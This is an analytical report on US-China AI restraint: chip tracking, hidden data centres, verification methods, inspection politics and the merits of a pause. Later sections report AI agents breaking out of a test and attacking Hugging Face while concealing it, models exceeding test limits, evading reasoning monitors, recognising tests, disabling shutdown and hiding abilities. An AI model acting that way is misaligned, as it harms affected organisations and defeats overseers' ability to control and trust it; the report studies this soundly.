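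Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The buildings that house the chips are even harder to find, and a search for the largest data centres located only 15 percent of the world's chips.

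Smuggling makes the national totals less reliable. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, an American indictment accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 62,000 chips.

A trusted server can also help show where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel but not invasive, and visits by inspectors as well established but invasive. Neither method helps with a chip that inspectors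 don't know about and that never connects to the internet.

A country can search for secret data centres by looking for the electricity their chips use and the heat they give off. Researchers often measure a data centre's size in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a study in which a computer program examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below that. Intelligence agencies may do better. But a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

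Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres use power at a steady rate day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. The records are also hard to get if the local power company won't cooperate.

These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a government could in principle hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but would find it much easier to put them in a mine or in what looks like an ordinary industrial building. Trucks could deliver the equipment to such a building without attracting attention.

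### What a hidden share of China's chips could do

Baker and colleagues write that in early 2025 the largest AI projects were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, running for several months. Suppose that one training run used 200,000 chips for three months, or 600,000 chip-months. If China hid a share *h* of its 1.12 million chips, it could repeat the run in

600,000 / (1,120,000 × *h*) months.

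The computation needed to train an equally good model falls by a factor of three each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite in their draft treaty. A year later, the same hidden chips would therefore need only a third of the time:

| Share hidden | Chips | Time needed now | Time needed after a year of efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 11,200 | 54 months | 18 months |
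| 5 percent | 56,000 | 11 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 percent | 112,000 | 5.4 months | 1.8 months |

Hiding 1 percent would achieve little at first. A government that did so would finish almost two years sooner by waiting a year for better methods than by starting immediately. Hiding 5 percent is more worrying, because after a year of efficiency gains the whole training run could fit between two annual inspections.

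The 56,000 chips would draw about 56 megawatts if they were as powerful as H100s, and satellites should be able to detect a single site of that size. But a government could split the chips among six sites of just over 9 megawatts each. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency.

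The example treats all chips as equally powerful, although many Chinese chips are weaker than American ones, and it leaves out the experiments developers do before a big run. The largest runs have also grown since early 2025. If they now take five times as much work, repeating one would take five times as long. So a cheater with a small share of the chips could probably copy an older model but would struggle to keep up with a rival that was still racing. But if both countries had agreed to stop, copying an older model and then improving it might be enough to get ahead.

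A stricter limit is harder to check because fewer chips are needed to break it. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 of them could reach that limit in about three days, and 100 in a shipping container could in about nine and a half months. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

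Inspectors would also have to check compliance with the treaty's limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that they could review training runs for forbidden new methods and check training data for AI-written text. A cheater would want to use the big monitored data centres because they hold most of the chips, and inspectors might catch the cheating there. But these checks would miss researchers who develop a method and train a model with it in a small secret data centre.

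### Checking what a known data centre computes

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to work out what its chips are doing. Most developers won't let a foreign government read their code and models, so researchers have proposed ways to check them without reading them. The version that Harack and colleagues describe would work roughly like this:

1. During training, the chips or the network equipment produce short codes from the program, the data and successive versions of the model. These codes reveal nothing about the files, but nobody can later substitute a different file that matches.
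2. The developer sends the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the codes and test whether the training followed the rules.
4. The neutral data centre tells the inspectors only whether the developer passed.

One possible test is to repeat randomly chosen pieces of the training and see whether the results match those the developer reported. This method is better at catching large violations than small ones. If a developer has faked 10 percent of the pieces, a random sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one fake. The chance falls to 26 percent if only 1 percent are fake.

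Power meters could reveal computing work that the developer did not declare. If the declared training would have used only 70 percent of the electricity that the chips consumed, the developer would have to explain the rest. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better ways to predict how much power a job should use, since a small secret job could go undetected within the margin of error.

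Engineers could go further and build the rules into the equipment. A hardware-enabled guarantee is a feature in a chip, or in a sealed device beside it, that proves the chip is following a rule or stops it from breaking one. For example, a chip might need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, or might be unable to exchange data quickly with more than a set number of other chips.

Some current AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that can prove which program they ran while keeping the data secret. But Harack and colleagues think new features inside chips would take several years to design, produce and spread to enough data centres. China and the United States would also have to trust each other's chips. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a buyer can't be sure it contains no secret way around the rule.

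Separate devices could be ready sooner, because they can use older and simpler chips that both sides could make or inspect together. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce some of them within months. Connecting them throughout the world's data centres would probably take longer. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters will probably be able to get around both kinds of hardware until researchers make substantial progress.

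A feature that can shut down a chip can also be used as a weapon. If Washington could cancel the licences of Chinese chips during a crisis, Beijing would be foolish to install them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, though this makes it harder to stop a real violation quickly.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and tests

Inspections by people need less new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres and chip factories as possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. More demanding audits, in which inspectors arrive at short notice, take chips apart and look for active deception, are not yet feasible.

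Whistleblowers are one of the few defences against undiscovered sites. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it each year. The chance that at least one person reports it in a given year is 87 percent if 100 people know, but 18 percent if 10 do. Large projects should therefore be harder to keep secret, but in practice people's decisions aren't independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme was huge, yet it stayed hidden for years.

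Baker and colleagues combine whistleblowers, interviews and spying with three kinds of hardware to make six layers of checks. If each layer independently had only a 30 percent chance of catching a cheater, together they would have an 88 percent chance. But a small, loyal team could defeat whistleblowers, interviews and human spies at once, so the real figure would probably be lower.

Inspectors can also test the models. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for rigorous tests before release for abilities such as writing attack code and deceiving people. Third parties would run the tests, and others could repeat them. For an agreement about dangerous abilities, tests are more suitable than a limit on training because two models trained with the same amount of computing can have very different abilities. Testing requires access to the model,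 even for a simpler measure such as perplexity.

A good test result may still be misleading, because the developer could submit a weaker model than the one it uses, or train its model to do badly on the test. Codes recorded during training could expose a substituted model, but not one trained to do badly. Testing only products that are already public would also miss everything a government keeps for itself.

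### Why inspection can make a country less safe

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because compliance is hard to monitor safely. Two rivals that build up their forces equally end up with the same balance but less money, so both would gain by agreeing to keep that balance at lower cost. But each side would have to reveal enough to show that it is complying without revealing so much that the other learns how to attack it, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

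According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s partly because he feared they would reveal how his security services worked, which would help foreign powers attack his government. A government may therefore have secrets to protect from inspectors even if it isn't hiding what they are looking for.

The problem is worse for some technologies than others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the work of political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to AI. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it.

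Missile silos are distinctive, so satellites can count them without anyone going inside. A plant that makes nuclear fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to go in, but they learn little there about the rest of the economy or the armed forces. Biotechnology is difficult to check because a fermentation tank can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and inspectors who visit it may learn valuable trade secrets.

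AI software resembles biotechnology, since the same model can help a programmer, a doctor or a general, and businesses and armies use it for almost everything. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to fail for this reason, but Daley thinks large-scale training falls somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. A big data centre is easy to see, but an inspector who goes inside might learn how quickly a country can expand its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve its intelligence agencies. In a crisis, a rival could also use a list of data centres to choose targets.

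Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make rules credible without exposing secrets. He and his colleagues earlier suggested that armed forces could put their chips in sealed, monitored containers and move them to undisclosed places, so that inspectors would know what the chips were doing but not where they were.

Daley is less confident. Even reports that contain only the words "within the limit" could, over many months, show how often a laboratory runs large experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. A country also has to worry about what future AI could learn from old reports. If it responds by revealing less, its rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more access, so better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach.

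### Which promises a rival could check

These problems affect the four things that a state can hold back very differently:

| What the state holds back | Can a rival check it now? | After several years of work? |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of development | It can find most large sites but not see what they compute | Probably, in declared data centres |
| Particular capabilities | Only in models that the state submits for testing | Partly |
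| Deployment and military use | Hardly at all | To a limited extent |
| Use of superiority against rivals | Only by watching what the state does | No better |

A slower pace is the easiest form of restraint to check because the biggest training runs need so many chips. Checking a ban on one capability, such as designing biological weapons, depends more on tests. Breaking such a ban may also take less computing, because a cheater can start from an existing model and train it further.

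Harack and colleagues think rules for AI in weapons could be only partly checked even after five years of serious effort. Armed forces will not want to show a rival their software, and could change it after the inspectors leave. That makes the Shenzhen understanding on human control very hard to check, even if the two governments agree on what it means.

Patell and Guest consider a promise not to exploit superiority the most important one for preventing a war. It is also the promise that inspectors can do least to support, because it concerns what a government will do later and gives them nothing to inspect now. A rival would notice an invasion, but might not know who was behind a cyberattack.

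### What an incident channel can reveal

The channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* likens to a nuclear hotline, could help them judge whether a cyberattack was accidental. If one country used it to explain an accidental attack, the other could check the explanation against its own records and would have some reason to believe it if the two matched.

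But a channel like this carries only what a government knows and chooses to report. A month without messages could mean that nothing had happened, that nobody had noticed a problem, or that one side was hiding one. The channel would also reveal nothing about a secret training run that went well. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly says that requiring developers to report on their own systems does not replace outside oversight.

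Honest reports could still build some trust. If China disclosed an embarrassing accident that American spies had already discovered, American officials would have a little more reason to believe its next report. Harack and colleagues are doubtful about a more ambitious idea, monitoring computers to detect AI emergencies automatically. They say nobody could verify such a system now, and that five years of work might or might not change that.

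### How much certainty is enough

No method will catch every violation, so governments have to decide what risk to accept. Daley recalls that by early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand for inspections under a nuclear test ban to seven a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Seismologists could estimate how many tests would go undetected with either number of inspections, but those estimates didn't settle how many the United States should tolerate.

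For AI, the equivalent question is how large a hidden training run a country could tolerate from a rival. Daley suggests starting with an agreement that only requires each side to announce its large runs in advance. A country that cheated would gain some surprise, but its rival would still be free to train, so both might accept weaker checks. Even then, inspectors would have to discover a secret run before it finished, because a model can't be taken back once a government has copied it.

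Scientists can work on such questions before politicians agree. An international group of seismologists spent two decades testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI researchers have barely begun this work. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed pilot programmes among the things the field still needed. In late November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries would still require further research and testing.

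Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that a few years of serious effort could make it possible to check compliance with rules for data centres. In September 2026, Amodei warned about AI agents on a timeline of only 6 to 12 months. If both estimates are roughly right, an agreement reached in time would at first have to rely on satellites, chip records, visiting inspectors and informants. These could probably expose a huge secret project but would be much less likely to find six ordinary-looking buildings with 9,000 chips each.

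## Whether restraint, if kept, would make AI safe and reliable

Even if the United States and China kept every promise to hold back, and inspectors could prove it, criminals could still misuse existing AI, and AI systems would still make mistakes. How much safer the world became would depend on what the two governments had agreed to hold back and how people used the time gained.

### Which kind of restraint reduces which risk

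A state can slow the pace of development, give up particular capabilities, limit military use, or refrain from exploiting its superiority. This is roughly what each would do about five risks if both countries kept to it:

| Risk | Slower pace | Giving up capabilities | Limits on military use | Not exploiting superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Delays it | Reduces it, if states give up AI that builds better AI | Little effect | No effect |
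| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Delays new kinds | Reduces it, except with models already public | No effect | No effect |
| Accidents in military use | Little effect | Some effect | Reduces them most | No effect |
| War between rivals | Eases the fear of a sudden lead | Some effect | Some effect | Reduces it most |
| Ordinary unreliability | Helps only if developers use the time | No effect | Limits the damage | No effect |

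Restraint towards a rival does almost nothing about ordinary unreliability, such as when a chatbot invents a court case or a program misreads an X-ray. An American promise never to subjugate China might reassure Chinese leaders, but it would not make the X-ray software in American hospitals more accurate.

Misuse could even get worse during a pause. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 attack six versions of the Firefox browser. The model built working attacks for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. So even if nobody trained a better model, more people could afford to misuse the existing ones each year. Defenders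 could use the same models to find and fix flaws, but they would have to get the fixes to users faster.

### What the extra time is for

Slowing AI development reduces the risk of losing control mainly by giving safety researchers more time. Suppose developers could build a dangerous system in 24 months, while safety researchers, at their present speed, need 36 months to learn how to control it. A 12-month pause in development would close the gap if the researchers kept working. Making safety research 50 percent faster would close it without a pause. But if companies spent the pause selling existing models and did no safety research, the researchers would still finish 12 months too late.

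Some of the research may also have to wait until a pause ends, because it needs more capable models to study. For this reason, Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

### Would a slower pace have prevented the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents also concealed what they were doing.

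Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

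All of this happened during testing, so limits on deployment would not have stopped it. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had also switched off safeguards used in the company's released models to see what the model could do. If developers used a pause to run many more such tests, they would create more opportunities for these accidents unless they also improved containment.

A slower pace would probably have postponed the attack on Hugging Face, since weaker agents could hardly have organised it. It would have done less to prevent the faulty set-up or the British institute's decision to allow internet access. People make more mistakes when hurried, but a careful tester could have avoided both problems without slowing AI down. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access as a standard part of its cyber tests.

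Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both its models and the people testing them. It identifies two problems with the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both in the safety documents it published with earlier models. The best argument for a slower pace that the incidents provide is probably that Anthropic knew about specific faults and built more powerful models before fixing them. But nobody knows whether a few more months would have been enough to fix them.

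Anthropic's discovery of the earliest of its four incidents shows why time alone isn't enough. The incident happened in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of its models' actions and missed the incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Only a good search would have revealed the January incident sooner, with or without a pause in development. A government could combine a pause with a search by requiring companies to finish the search before they train their next model.

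### Models that recognise a test

More testing is also less useful if models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, found that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Suppose a model breaks its rules in one task out of 1,000, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, running 3,000 would give a 95 percent chance of exposing the problem. If it recognised 90 percent of them, the chance would fall to about 26 percent, and testers would need 30,000 tests to get back to 95 percent. A developer could spend a whole pause on testing and still be wrongly confident that its model is safe. Researchers would do better to spend some of the pause making tests harder to recognise,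 or learning to see what a model is doing without relying on its behaviour.

In Anthropic's four incidents, the models made the opposite mistake. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly with their tasks. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. A model that mistakes the real world for a test can therefore be dangerous, as can one that behaves well only in tests.

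### How long until someone else catches up?

The most common objection to a pause is that other developers would use it to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with publicly available closed ones. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

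Other measures give different gaps. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, but they are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 did about as well in October as the best closed models had in March and April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The cybersecurity gap may be narrowing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

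A pause by both countries would also stop the Chinese companies that make Kimi and GLM, so it might last longer than the few months these figures seem to suggest. The concern would then be a developer in a third country, which could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and start about three months behind the best public models. It would reach the leaders' level in three months if it advanced at their usual speed, in six months at half that speed, and in a year at a quarter of it.

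A developer outside the United States and China would probably progress slowly, because it would have far fewer chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, about 10 percent to China, and 18 percent to all other countries combined.

Computing power gives another way to estimate the time. Suppose the third country's best developer has a tenth of the computing power that the leaders used for their last models. It can make up the difference by buying chips and finding methods that need less computation. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Scher and colleagues' treaty proposal estimates that better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year.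 If the developer keeps up with both trends, its effective computing power grows 7.5-fold a year, and it closes the tenfold gap in log 10 / log 7.5 years, or about 14 months.

| What the third country's developer can do | Yearly growth in effective computing | Time to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips and improve its methods at the usual rate | 7.5-fold | 14 months |
| Improve its methods, but buy no more chips | 3-fold | 25 months |
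| Improve its methods half as fast, and buy no more chips | 1.7-fold | 50 months |

A hundredfold gap would take twice as long to close in each case. The calculation assumes that the developer trains its model from scratch, so it may overestimate the time for a developer that starts from Kimi.

The two leading states could probably pause for about one to two years before anyone else reached their level, which fits Scher and colleagues' estimate of a couple of years. They could extend the pause by withholding chips from other countries and keeping new methods secret. But withholding chips is a way to force others to stop, which goes beyond self-restraint.

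The developer that caught up might also be less careful. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks involving cyberattacks and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A long pause that ended with a less careful developer in the lead could leave the world worse off, unless researchers in the pausing countries had found safety methods it was willing to copy.

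### What would pile up during a pause

Another objection is that chips and ideas would accumulate during a pause on training larger models. If the leaders' chips and methods kept improving at the rates above, their first training run after a one-year pause could be effectively 7.5 times as large as their last one before it, and after a two-year pause it could be 56 times as large. Without a pause, they would have reached the same size through several intermediate models, and could have learned from the faults of each before building the next.

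Governments could respond by ending the pause gradually. Suppose they let the effective computing power used in the largest training run double each quarter, counting better methods as well as more chips. The effective computing power available would itself be growing by about 65 percent a quarter, so developers would need more than two and a half years to use up the backlog from a one-year pause. If the limit rose by only 50 percent a quarter, they would never use it up, and the pause would become a permanent slowdown. Either limit would be hard to enforce, because better methods are harder for inspectors to detect than chips.

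Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train larger models. That would shrink the backlog but hurt the economy. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of US output in 2027.

### What delay would cost

A pause would also delay any benefits that better AI could bring to medicine and science. If more capable AI would save a million lives a year, a one-year pause would lead to a million more deaths. If the feared disaster would kill all eight billion people on Earth, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, as long as it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 8,000. If the worst plausible disaster would kill ten million, the pause would have to lower the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

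This is a strong argument for a pause if human extinction is a real possibility, but only if developers use the time well. If they didn't, the million lives would be lost and the danger might not shrink. The death toll from a pause could also be lower than a million, since doctors and scientists would keep the AI they already had. If clinical trials hold up new treatments more than a lack of ideas does, a year's delay in AI would delay treatments by less than a year. Limits on military use would hardly slow medicine at all.

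### China's standards for AI at home

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, China published new guidelines for making AI safe. The next day the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun cited them as part of China's work to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable", Xinhua reported.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This is the third version of the framework in three years. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in the second version about losing control of AI and the misuse of open-source models. The third version warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may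 be unable to predict or control how fast it develops.

TC260 makes innovation the "first priority" and wants safety to develop alongside it, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Much of its document deals with ordinary unreliability. Models invent facts because they have learned from limited data about a complicated world, and TC260 accepts that decisions based on statistics can't be absolutely reliable. Developers may also train models on badly labelled data, and a system that works in one setting may fail when conditions change. TC260's recommendations include trying out new products under supervision, in conditions where mistakes do limited harm. It would match precautions to how people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, and it gives separate advice to those who develop, install, run and use AI.

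TC260 says little about rivalry with other countries, except to complain that some of them use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. It mentions no limit that China would keep to reassure the United States.

The guidelines are not compulsory, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said regulators could use them as a yardstick when they supervise companies (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). More specific requirements for companies that offer generative AI appear in SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the basic safety of such services that took effect in November 2025.

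Reliability depends more on standards like these than on restraint towards rivals, partly because a country can benefit from adopting them even if no other country does. A Chinese hospital is better off with a program that misreads fewer X-rays, whatever American companies do. China's regulators can also send inspectors into Chinese companies without negotiating access with Washington. Restraint would still help by removing an excuse for testing less thoroughly.

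Standards help much less with the risk of losing control of AI. TC260 says that AI must always stay under human control, but it also reports that some models have disabled shutdown commands and that others have hidden their abilities when they recognised a test. Researchers know how to measure how often a program misreads an X-ray, so a regulator can require a company to do it. They don't yet know how to show that a highly capable agent will stay under control, so a regulator who demanded proof would have to accept weak evidence or keep the agent off the market until researchers found a way to provide it.
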